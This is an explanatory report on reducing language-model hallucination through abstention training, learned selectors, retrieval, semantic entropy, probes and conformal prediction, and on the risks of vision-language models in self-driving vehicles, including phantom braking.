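In their October 2026 study, Terven and colleagues compared teaching Qwen3-14B to abstain with leaving it unchanged while training a separate selector to check its answers. The selector is a second copy of the model with a small set of added weights, trained to predict whether a proposed answer is right. The system shows the answer only if the predicted probability is above a set threshold.

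Before testing, the researchers calibrated the selector's predictions on 500 TriviaQA questions. They also tried a simpler filter, calibrated the same way, that uses the original model's estimate of whether its answer is right. All training used TriviaQA, so Natural Questions tested performance on unfamiliar data.

The table gives right and wrong answers per hundred questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%. For RL, it shows the version with the best average score on TriviaQA.

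| Method | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong | Natural Questions: right | Natural Questions: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the bar | 45.3 | 34.1 | 14.8 | 42.3 |
| RL | 21.5 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Calibrated filter | 15.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| Learned selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.1 |

On TriviaQA, the selector gave 11 more right answers than the filter, with about the same number of wrong ones. It also responded much better to changes in the bar. When the bar rose from 65% to 85%, the selector's coverage fell from about 41% to 21%, while the RL model's fell by only 2 percentage points. Telling the RL model to be more careful evidently had little effect, even though it had been trained with several different bars.

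However, this does not show that selectors are better than RL in general. Each RL run used only 504 training questions, while the selector used 2,000, and the RL results varied widely. TruthRL used a different training method and a better grader.

On Natural Questions, every method scored worse than a system that never answers. With an 85% bar, at most about 15% of the selector's answers should have been wrong, but the automatic grader marked 34% of them wrong. Some of those were probably right, because a reviewer who checked 150 responses from the two datasets found 40 that the grader had wrongly rejected, although the researchers did not choose the sample to be representative. Correcting the reviewed cases brought the selector's score on Natural Questions close to zero, but not clearly above it.

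### What lowered the rates of Argon and Carbon?

The low hallucination rates of Google's Gemini 4 models seem to result from training that rewards abstention. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Argon had a hallucination rate of 15% on AA-Omniscience at launch and answered 51% of the questions correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% and answered 63% correctly. (Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* gives Astra's rate as 54%.) Argon therefore gave about 7 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 19 or 20 for Astra, but it also gave 12 fewer correct answers.

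But a pattern that resembles the effect of a training method is weak evidence that Google used that method. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's model card lists the usual kinds of training data and typical methods. He also reports that hallucinations are down, but an explanation from Google of what lowered the rate for either Argon or Carbon is hard to find. Argon is a new model that he considers much stronger than Gemini 3.8 Flash in nearly every way. Its pretraining may also have reduced hallucinations, so nobody outside Google can credit the drop to fine-tuning alone.

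Some of the apparent improvement probably didn't come from training. Argon's rate was 15% at launch and 4% on 1 November, after Artificial Analysis revised the question set. Unless Google changed the model in those few weeks, the new questions probably account for most of the difference.

### Errors the model makes with confidence

Training a model to abstain works best when its errors show some sign of doubt. Suppose someone asks a chatbot eight times when a small-town library opened, and it gives eight different dates. The spread shows it is guessing, and training can teach it to abstain in such cases. But if several websites in its training data repeated the false date of 1911, it may answer 1911 all eight times with high confidence.

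GRPO cannot learn from that group because all eight responses earn the same reward. SFT could teach the model the right date, but it would correct only that fact and could disturb others, as happens when fine-tuning adds new knowledge. The model's other false beliefs would still be undetectable from its confidence.

Rewards based on agreement can make this worse. In the RL method that An and Xu propose, the model gives ten answers to a question and labels each one "sure" or "unsure". It earns a reward for "sure" if at least five of the answers have the same meaning, whether or not they are right. A separate reward for correct answers is meant to prevent abuse, but it is zero if all ten answers are wrong in the same way, so training still favours "sure". The method still kept far more right answers than R-Tuning on unfamiliar questions, with 62% on TriviaQA compared with 26%.

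Confident errors are common in the models studied so far. Zhang and colleagues found that many of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on Natural Questions had confidence above 0.8. CalibraRL's extra penalty for such errors raised accuracy on the questions the model answered by only about 1 percentage point. Wei and colleagues report that TruthRL greatly reduced wrong answers among high-confidence responses but did not eliminate them. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, their model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%.

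A selector has the same difficulty if it relies on information already in the model. In the experiment by Terven and colleagues, the selector scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 85% of the time, compared with 78% for the model's own estimate. Raising the score required to accept an answer removes many errors, but it removes right answers before it removes the highest-scoring wrong ones. To catch those, a system needs information from outside the model, such as a document or a reading from another sensor.

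## What do retrieval, checking and abstention rules add?

A model that is confidently wrong gives few signs of its error, but documents found through web search can contradict it, and search doesn't require changing the model's weights. In one demanding test, search halved a leading model's hallucination rate, though about three in ten of its claims still failed the test's checks. Other methods check for signs that the model is guessing, or set a rule for when to withhold its answer.

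### Checking the source and the claim

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations rather than on single questions. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model reads the conversation and asks two follow-up questions, so the tested model replies three times. The tested model is instructed to cite sources for its factual claims.

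For every subject except programming, an automatic judge extracts individual claims and runs two checks on each. It first checks whether the cited source exists and matches the details given. It then checks whether the source supports the claim, which can require reading the full paper. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. In one example, a model cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA but described its questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The claim passed the first check but failed the second, because the paper specifies that the answers should not change over time.

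Programming replies rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for software packages and functions that do not exist. If it finds even one, it counts the whole reply as a hallucination.

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the 250 questions in each of the other three subjects and checked up to five claims per reply. The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that they tested both with and without web search.

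| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped both models a great deal on research and medicine, but hallucination rates rose slightly for Opus 4.5 on programming and for GPT-5.2 on law. Chance could explain increases that small.

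On the research questions, search reduced the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, it reduced bad references from 28.1% to 6.4% and unsupported content from 73.8% to 51.6%. Part of the drop in unsupported content must come from the drop in bad references, because an invented paper cannot support a claim.

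The two effects can be separated using the overall rates. Among claims that correctly cited a real source, the share that the source did not support fell with web search from about 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5, but only from about 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2.

Fan and colleagues suggest that file formats are part of the problem. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources. Some of Opus 4.5's lead may therefore come from choosing pages it could read.

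Some of the claims counted in a rate of 30% may be true. A true claim fails if the cited page supports only part of it, and a reference to a real court case can fail because the year is wrong. The test is especially hard for a model without search, which has to cite sources from memory. The judge also makes mistakes. On just over 120 claims about research papers, it agreed with the consensus of two human annotators about content 87.9% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

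These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the problem also appears outside this test. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models frequently add unsupported or contradictory statements even when given relevant documents.

### Errors that come back in later replies

In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Each time the model replies, it receives the whole conversation, including its own mistakes, and may treat those mistakes as established. Models later repeated between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references from their first replies to research questions. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166, and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256.

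Most bad references were not repeated, so repetition probably explains only some of the increase. Follow-up questions may also be harder, since they tend to ask for more detail. Programming conversations showed the opposite trend. They usually narrowed from a broad request to fixing a particular function, which left less room for invention.

Having a model reason more before each reply can also improve it without retraining, but the results were uneven. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reasoned more also wrote longer replies with more references, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

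### Correct answers with the wrong sources

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, use retrieval and reach a very large public. The AI startup Oumi tested them for the New York Times with 4,326 searches taken from SimpleQA. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% of the summaries were correct in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to Gemini 3.

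Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. As a result, the number of searches per hundred that returned a correct and fully supported answer fell from about 54 to 40.

The system sometimes made errors even when it had found the right page. In one case, it found the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but wrote in its summary that there was no record of his induction.

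Google said the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's answers are wrong, which could explain at most a third of the 9% of summaries marked incorrect in February. Google's second objection is stronger. OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one model had failed to answer correctly, so the error rate on ordinary searches is probably lower. The Decoder's estimate of millions of wrong answers an hour is doubtful because it applies the 9% to all of Google's searches.

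Oumi also used its own AI model for the checking, and Google's system can give different summaries for identical searches made seconds apart. Neither problem obviously skews the results for one date more than the other, so the change in sourcing is harder to dismiss than the exact percentages.

### Asking the same question ten times

If no document is available, a system can still look for signs of guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked each question twice and withheld the answer if the two replies disagreed. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to many replies, using semantic entropy to measure how much their meanings vary.

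Suppose the model answers the question about the small-town library ten times. Another language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "It opened in 1911" and "The library dates from 1911" belong together despite the different wording. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is

*S* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Ten answers with the same meaning form one group and give an entropy of 0. Ten answers split into groups of four, three, two and one give about 1.28, and ten different dates give ln 10, or about 2.30. The system withholds the answer if the entropy is above a chosen threshold. Without the grouping, ten different ways of saying 1911 would also score 2.30, and the model would seem to be guessing even though only the phrasing varied.

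There is reason to expect this to catch many errors. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) found in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that many hallucinations are random guesses, which change when someone rewords the question, rather than persistent false beliefs.

The method misses errors that the model repeats consistently. If all ten answers give the same false date, the entropy is 0, as it would be for a correct answer that the model knew well. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only arbitrary errors, not systematic ones. The method can also raise false alarms, because a model asked to name a French city might give ten different correct answers, which would produce high entropy.

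Sampling has the same weakness with images. A model that mistakes a life-size advertisement on a bus for a pedestrian may well do so in every sample.

### Reading the model's internal state

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether its answer will be right. To train one, a researcher puts questions with known answers to the model, records the activity of one layer as a list of numbers *h*, and labels each case right or wrong. The probe then learns a weight for each number, in a vector *w*, and an offset *b*, so that

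estimated chance of being right = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

The language model itself does not change.

In Kazei's experiments, internal activity was a better guide than the question's wording for two small models, but not clearly better for a third model tested on the same questions. A probe has to be trained and tested separately for each model, and it may learn which kinds of question are difficult without learning to recognize a particular error.

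Outside researchers often cannot use probes on commercial models because developers keep the internal activity private. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) therefore uses the probabilities of the tokens the model produces, which some services reveal. It treats these as a sequence because averaging them discards useful information. Suppose a model gives nine tokens of an answer a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, the year, only 0.20. The geometric mean is about 0.84, the same as if the model had given every token a probability of 0.84, while the sequence shows that the doubt is concentrated in the year.

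### Stating the stakes in the prompt

A developer can also ask the model to decide for itself when to abstain. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this by prompting the model, without training it. The prompt asked the model to state its confidence, gave it principles about honesty and evidence, and announced a score of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Under these scores, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 70% likely to be right.

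The table compares four approaches, all using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure ones. The confidence filter shows only the answers with the highest stated confidence, and the researchers set it to show as many answers as I-CALM produced.

| Method | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 45 | 52 | 3 |
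| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| Confidence filter | 38 | 18 | 44 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |

I-CALM removed more than half of the wrong answers, along with about nine right ones. Zong and colleagues checked this by asking the model for its best guess after each abstention. The model had withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right.

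The simpler filter did slightly better than I-CALM on this model, but I-CALM did better on the other two. The plain instruction to admit uncertainty had unpredictable effects. When given that instruction, Meta's Llama 3 8B answered only about 2 questions in 1,000.

GPT-5 mini also did not keep to the stated threshold. If it had answered only when its chance of being right was above 70%, fewer than 30% of its answers would have been wrong, but 35.5% were. A prompt can make a model more cautious without guaranteeing a particular error rate.

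### A threshold with a guaranteed average

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold with a proven limit on the average error rate. Suppose a classifier gives each object in a camera image a probability for each label, such as pedestrian, cyclist or post. The developer sets aside 1,000 labelled images not used in training. Each gets a score of 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, so a higher score means a worse prediction.

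For a target error rate of 5%, the developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and finds the position of the threshold:

*k* = (1,000 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 950.95, rounded up to 951

If the 951st smallest score is 0.92, the system keeps every label for a new image that has a score of 0.92 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.08. If the classifier gives 0.70 to pedestrian, 0.25 to cyclist and 0.05 to post, the system reports "pedestrian or cyclist", and the car can allow for both. Some robot planners use such lists to decide when to ask a person for help.

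The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new image is drawn in the same way as the other 1,000, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). The chance that its score is among the lowest 951 is 951/1,001, just over 95%, and in all those cases the list includes the right label. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, but the lists are longer and therefore less useful.

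A chatbot has too many possible answers to list, so a related method, conformal risk control, shows an answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold. With 1,000 test questions and a 5% target, the developer picks the lowest threshold at which at most 49 questions receive a wrong answer, provided the same holds at every higher threshold. The limit is 49 because the calculation adds one possible error for the new question, and 50/1,001 is just under 5%.

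This 5% is a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. If the system answers only 20 of 100 questions, 5 of those 20 answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Neither version of the method can show whether a particular case, such as the pedestrian in front of the car, is one of the 5%.

The average can also hide frequent errors in a dangerous group of cases. If 90% of the images were taken in daytime and the list misses the right label in 2% of them, it could miss the right label in 32% of the night images and still meet the 5% target overall. A developer can calibrate separately for day and night, but this approach works only for differences that someone has thought of and collected enough data on.

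The most serious limitation for driving is that the new cases must resemble the calibration cases. If the developer collected all 1,000 images in dry weather, the argument no longer holds in snow. The selector tested by Terven and colleagues did not use conformal prediction, but it illustrates the risk. After calibration on one quiz, it appeared to exceed its intended error rate on a different set of questions. Consecutive video frames cause a related problem because they are nearly identical, so a thousand frames from one drive contain far less information than a thousand separate scenes.

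Even on similar data, the true rate at which the list includes the right label depends somewhat on which calibration images happen to be chosen. With 1,000 calibration images, that rate will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%.

Much lower error targets need more calibration data. To guarantee no more than one miss in a million, the developer would need at least 999,999 cases. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the sorted scores, so the system has to keep every label.

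### What can run in moving traffic

A two-second check is barely noticeable in a chatbot but far too slow for a car that may have to brake at once. Probes are fast enough, because for a model with 8 billion weights, a typical probe needs about 4,000 multiplications, while the model needs roughly 8 billion to produce a single token. Token probabilities also add almost no delay, because the model already computes them to generate text. Calibrating a conformal threshold takes a long time, but applying it takes almost none because the car only has to compare two numbers.

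Semantic entropy is harder to fit into the time available. Generating ten answers takes about ten times the computation of generating one, and the system then has to compare the meanings of up to 45 pairs. Generating the ten in parallel saves time but needs more hardware. For a driving model that outputs paths, the comparison could take much less computation, because a program can measure the distance between two paths without a language model. Writing out a long chain of reasoning, or a confidence statement after each answer, also adds delay.

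A car can look up the speed limit or the position of a crossing on a stored map, but no document records whether a child is standing on the crossing now. That is a bigger obstacle than speed, though web search is also too slow for a decision about braking. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that three leading models of late 2025 scored between 73% and 84% on tasks with web search, but only 39% to 46% on questions about images. The two sets of questions differ, so the gap does not measure how much search helps, but it suggests that good results with search are a poor guide to how well a model describes a picture.

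The fast methods depend on information the model already has, so a confident mistake about the scene can pass all of them. The closest equivalent to a document is a second sensor, such as radar or lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses). Its reading can, within a fraction of a second, contradict a camera model's report that a crossing is empty, and some vehicle monitors use this. But the sensor has to be able to tell the relevant things apart. Radar would detect the solid bus behind the picture of the walking woman, while lidar could show that the supposed pedestrian is flat.

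## What do language models do in vehicles, and how could a false output cause harm?

A false output from a language model is dangerous in traffic only if a person or a machine acts on it. Some models in cars only talk to the people inside, while others choose the car's path. Suppose a bus stopped at the kerb carries a life-size advertisement of a woman walking, and a model describes her as a pedestrian stepping into the road. The consequences depend on which of these jobs the model has.

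### Talking to passengers and labelling data

The voice assistant in the cabin is furthest from the controls. Volkswagen, for example, announced in January 2024 that it would add ChatGPT to its IDA assistant, and said ChatGPT would have no access to the vehicle's data. An assistant with access to the cameras might warn the driver about the woman, but the driver would have to believe the warning and brake, and could look at the bus first. Bad advice about something harder to check, such as the meaning of a warning light, is more likely to cause harm.

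Language models also label recordings of past drives, which developers use to train other models. Nvidia's Alpamayo models do this. They are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in images and text and also output actions, such as a path for the car. According to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*, the newest model can cut the time to label a dataset from months to days, and Nvidia has released software that writes the labels without human annotators.

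In the recording with the bus, the human driver probably went past without slowing down, so the label "pedestrian stepping into the road" would be paired with a path that keeps going. One such label among thousands would matter little. But if the labelling model often made this mistake, a driving model trained on its labels could learn to treat advertisements as people or, much worse, to keep going when a real person steps out. Developers have time to catch the error, for example by comparing the labels with lidar readings or with what the driver did. If they miss it, it can affect every car that runs the trained model.

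*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by Nvidia's researchers, reports that some labelling tools used for earlier datasets saw the whole video clip, so they explained a driver's decision by an event that had not happened yet. A model trained on those labels would learn to explain decisions by events it could not have observed, much as a chatbot trained on examples about facts it doesn't know can learn to answer confidently without knowing.

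### Advising the planner

A language model can advise a vehicle's planner, the software that chooses its path, by interpreting the scene. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such an arrangement in the company's robotaxis. One part of the system combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another, a vision-language model (VLM) trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the VLM can signal that the car should turn around or take another route, even if the lane is physically clear.

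Both parts feed a third network, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. The VLM is therefore an adviser, but to another neural network rather than to a conventional planner with hand-written rules. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the company chose this design because VLMs reason well about a scene but are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness.

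If Waymo's VLM mistook the advertisement for a pedestrian, the lidar data would still show the flat side of a bus. The network that generates the path would receive both inputs, and its training would determine which one prevailed. A separate validation layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that risks a collision. This layer is a good defence against a path that leads into a real pedestrian, but it may be less useful against a needless stop, because stopping on an empty street causes no collision and may break no rule.

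The driverless-truck company Kodiak uses a VLM differently. Its paper *LLMs Take the Wheel* describes a system in which the model represents images and phrases as lists of numbers and measures how well they match. In every cycle, the software compares the camera image with phrases such as "emergency vehicles" or "person close to the camera". The model can output a score instead of a sentence, so a false output would be a high score for a fire engine that isn't there or a low score for one that is. Requiring a high score in several consecutive cycles would remove many brief false alarms but would also delay the response to a real fire engine.

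### Choosing the path

A VLA has the most direct influence on the controls. Alpamayo-R1 takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a short piece of reasoning and then produces a path. Each step depends on everything before it, so the probability of a given reason and path is

P(reason, path | scene) = P(reason | scene) × P(path | scene, reason)

If the model writes that a pedestrian is stepping out, it becomes more likely to produce a path in which the car brakes. The images also influence the path, so a false sentence may not change it. A final component turns the result into 64 points a tenth of a second apart, using accelerations and curves that a car can follow. This component does not check whether the car has a reason to brake.

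Nvidia's researchers also used reinforcement learning to make the paths match the reasons, and report that consistency improved by 37%. This is useful when the reason is right, but it also makes a wrong reason more likely to affect how the car drives.

If the car is travelling at 54 km/h, or 15 metres per second, and brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 2.5 seconds, after about 19 metres. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, covering 22.5 metres, and then brakes just as hard. If the gap between the cars was 20 metres, the second car hits the first at about 20 km/h. If the false pedestrian had disappeared after a tenth of a second, the first car would have slowed by only about 2 km/h.

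Before then, another sensor could contradict the error, a separate program could reject the path, or a supervising driver could press the accelerator. But the driver is a weak safeguard if they have only a second to notice the mistake and override it.

### What runs on public roads in late 2026

Waymo carries passengers without a driver, and its posts imply that a version of its VLM runs in the cars. The company says its largest models are too big for a vehicle, so it uses them to train smaller ones with a similar structure. The posts do not give the size of the onboard VLM, how often the car consults it or how much it affects the path. Waymo has also built EMMA, a research model based on Gemini that takes images and a command such as "turn left" and outputs the car's future positions. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents EMMA's results on academic benchmarks. Waymo's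 later account of its driving system describes a different design.

Kodiak says in an undated post that it has integrated vision-language models into its trucks' driving system, but that work on the chip meant to run them is continuing. It is unclear from the post what the trucks use now.

Sources differ on how Nvidia's Alpamayo is used in cars. Kundu, in *Nvidia's Alpamayo AI platform for autonomous cars will debut in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA*, calls the CLA the first passenger car to feature Alpamayo. But according to IT-Online's *Nvidia's Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026), Alpamayo models are teachers for smaller models and are not meant to run directly in vehicles. Nvidia's developer site also describes Alpamayo 1 as a research foundation. Both accounts could be right if the CLA runs a smaller model trained with Alpamayo's help, but it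 is unclear how much of the car's behaviour comes from such a model.

Response.jp's *自動運転AI「Alpamayo」を体験、考えて走るAIの実力…GTC 2026* (2026) describes the safeguards on a reporter's ride in a CLA in March 2026. Staff said the car ran conventional driving software in parallel with an end-to-end model, a single network that turns sensor data into driving output. The system was Level 2, which means a person must supervise it at all times.

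Nvidia and its partners are also planning Level 4 vehicles, which need no human driver within a defined area. *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (Zurvas, 2026) reports that the two companies extended their partnership in October. A week later, Potter wrote in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of Nvidia's European robotaxi, van and truck projects was yet a full commercial service on public roads. In China, the carmaker Li Auto began releasing to customers in 2025 a driver-assistance system that it calls a VLA, which also needs a supervising driver.

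| System | Role of the language model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's IDA with ChatGPT | Talks to people in the cabin | Consumer product |
| Alpamayo 1 and 2 Super | Label data and train smaller models | Development tools |
| Waymo's driving VLM | Advises the network that generates the path | Apparently in driverless taxis, in a smaller version |
| Kodiak's VLM | Looks for unusual hazards | Integrated, according to Kodiak; current use unclear |
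| Waymo's EMMA | Outputs the path | Research |
| Nvidia's system in the Mercedes CLA | Alpamayo's exact role undisclosed | Supervised driver assistance |
| Li Auto's VLA | Outputs the path | Supervised driver assistance |

Waymo says VLMs are too slow for control, while *Alpamayo-R1* reports a delay of only 99 milliseconds in road tests. Both claims may be true of different designs, since the Nvidia researchers worked with models of at most 7 billion weights and used a separate fast component to generate the path. A short delay also doesn't resolve Waymo's complaint about spatial awareness.

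Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate" and that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), which published the interview, points out that the standards he favours suit a company with Waymo's head start. It names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems. That label does not show whether a car contains a language model, because an end-to-end system can drive without one.

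### Invented, missed and misjudged objects

The false pedestrian is an example of an invented object. A driving model can also miss an object, misjudge its position or motion, or give a reason that doesn't match its action. These errors differ in how they cause harm and in what can stop them.

When a model misses an object, the car loses time it needs to brake. If a child is standing 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 54 km/h, and the car needs 19 metres to stop, it must start braking within the next 11 metres, or about three quarters of a second. If the model reports for a full second that the crossing is clear, the car can no longer stop before reaching the child. The faster part of the system may detect the child anyway if the model only gives advice, but if the model chooses the path, something outside it has to intervene.

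In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi crashed because its software predicted that an oncoming Toyota Prius would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The robotaxi stopped halfway through a left turn, and the Prius went straight on and hit it, injuring people in both cars. In March 2023, another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus because its software had estimated the position of the rear from the dimensions of a normal bus. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* adds that the lidar had detected the bus correctly, but the model rejected the reading. A second sensor helps only if the system gives enough weight to its readings.

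*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* divides the errors more finely, into phantom objects, missed objects, blind regions, two kinds of displacement, and delay. In its simulated crossing, delay and displacement were among the errors that significantly increased the risk of collision, so an accurate report that arrives late can be as dangerous as an invented one.

A mismatch between a model's stated reason and its action may cause no immediate harm. Suppose a car brakes correctly for a cyclist, but the model's explanation cites a red light. An engineer who trusted the explanation would misunderstand how the car works. It is more dangerous when the explanation is appropriate but the action is wrong, as when the model writes "yielding to the pedestrian" and outputs a path that keeps the car's speed. Nvidia's researchers suggest that written reasoning could support safety checks while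 the car is driving, but those checks would also have to examine the planned path, since a check that read only the sentence would approve it.

### Is phantom braking a hallucination?

Phantom braking is when a vehicle brakes hard for no apparent reason. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, considers it the same problem as a chatbot's falsehoods. In her IEEE Spectrum essay, she argued that cars and chatbots both use statistical reasoning to guess what should come next, and gave the example of a car braking for a shadow. In a 2024 interview with The Deep View, she said that "the hallucination problem in computer vision is the same as in generative AI".

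Cummings also studied more than 200 crashes involving Cruise, Waymo and Zoox vehicles between December 2021 and November 2023. About half involved a car detecting something that did not exist, and only 10% involved a failure to detect an object, according to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025). Nearly half were rear-end collisions, about twice the share for human drivers. These figures are good evidence that needless braking matters, but not that language models cause it, since the crashes happened before Waymo published its accounts of a driving VLM. A rear-end collision also does not by itself show that the car in front made a false detection.

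Phantom braking also occurs in much simpler systems. In 2018, Nissan announced a recall of more than 100,000 Rogues because their automatic emergency braking could mistake roadside objects for obstacles, Automotive Fleet reports.

The best argument against the comparison is that a car may brake for nothing without "believing" that anything is there. Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Phantom braking in automated vehicles* using signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well a system can tell a real object from noise and how much evidence it needs before it acts. A car that brakes on weak evidence will miss fewer people but stop more often for nothing.

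Suppose that failing to brake for a real pedestrian is 100 times as bad as braking for nothing. If *p* is the probability that a pedestrian is there, braking is the better choice when

100*p* > 1 − *p*

which means whenever *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%. At *p* = 2%, a perfectly calibrated car should brake, and 49 times out of 50 the road will be empty. The car has made no false claim, because it estimated the risk correctly and acted cautiously.

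"Hallucination" is a reasonable word when the perception software reports a pedestrian with 97% confidence on an empty crossing, but it is misleading when the software gives a probability of 2% and the planner brakes to be safe. The driver behind sees the same thing in both cases, and only the car's internal records show which one happened. The two cases need different remedies. Raising the probability at which the planner brakes would stop the cautious braking, but the car would also fail to brake for more real pedestrians. The confident error calls for better training or another sensor.

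Cummings is right that the two technologies have much in common. Both can fail on inputs unlike their training data, and developers often give them no way to abstain. But "the same" goes too far, because a model can learn what people look like but cannot work out a birthday it has never seen. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she also notes that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Much of this variation comes from choosing words at random according to their probabilities, and developers can turn that off without making the answers any truer. An object detector may give the same wrong answer to the same image every time.

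A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a language model that drives, so O'Toole, in *Do Driverless Cars Hallucinate Electric Sheep?*, is wrong to treat language models and driverless cars as very different things. Abuelsamid (2024), in *Automated Driving Isn't Magic and Shouldn't Be Treated as Such*, more accurately describes perception networks as similar to language models in concept but not identical.

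### What a chatbot's score says about a driving model

Gemini 4 Argon has a 4% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, which tests recall. A driving model has to interpret what is in front of it, so a car using a Gemini-based VLM would not necessarily misread 4% of scenes. Developers also usually fine-tune a model and make it smaller before using it for driving. Either step could change its error rate, so they have to measure the rate on driving scenes.

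Even when measured on driving scenes, a single error rate doesn't show which kind of error a model makes or how long the error lasts. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images show a pedestrian on a crossing, and a model is wrong 1% of the time whether or not someone is there. It would find 99 pedestrians and miss one, but it would also report 999 who aren't there, so 91% of the pedestrians it reported wouldn't exist. A model that always reported an empty crossing would be wrong only 0.1% of the time, but it would miss all 100 pedestrians.

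A chatbot's score on factual questions is more relevant where driving depends on general knowledge. Waymo uses Gemini partly for its knowledge of the world, which may help a car interpret a police officer's hand signals or a burning vehicle. In one of Vanhoucke's examples, someone asks a VLM whether they can park in a spot on a Wednesday at 4pm, and it replies that they can stay for up to an hour. To answer correctly, the model must read the sign accurately and apply the rule. A model that often invents facts might well invent a parking rule too, but its score on factual questions is very weak evidence of whether it would detect a child in front of the car.

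## Has fine-tuning on driving data removed hallucination?

No published measurement shows that fine-tuning on driving data has removed hallucination. In the clearest before-and-after comparison, fine-tuning on driving scenes removed about one wrong answer in six, and the best model still got more than a third of the questions wrong. Other papers on fine-tuned driving models report how closely the planned path follows a human driver's and don't measure hallucination. The general models that developers start from also make many errors in traffic scenes, though the number depends heavily on what researchers ask.

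### General models looking at traffic

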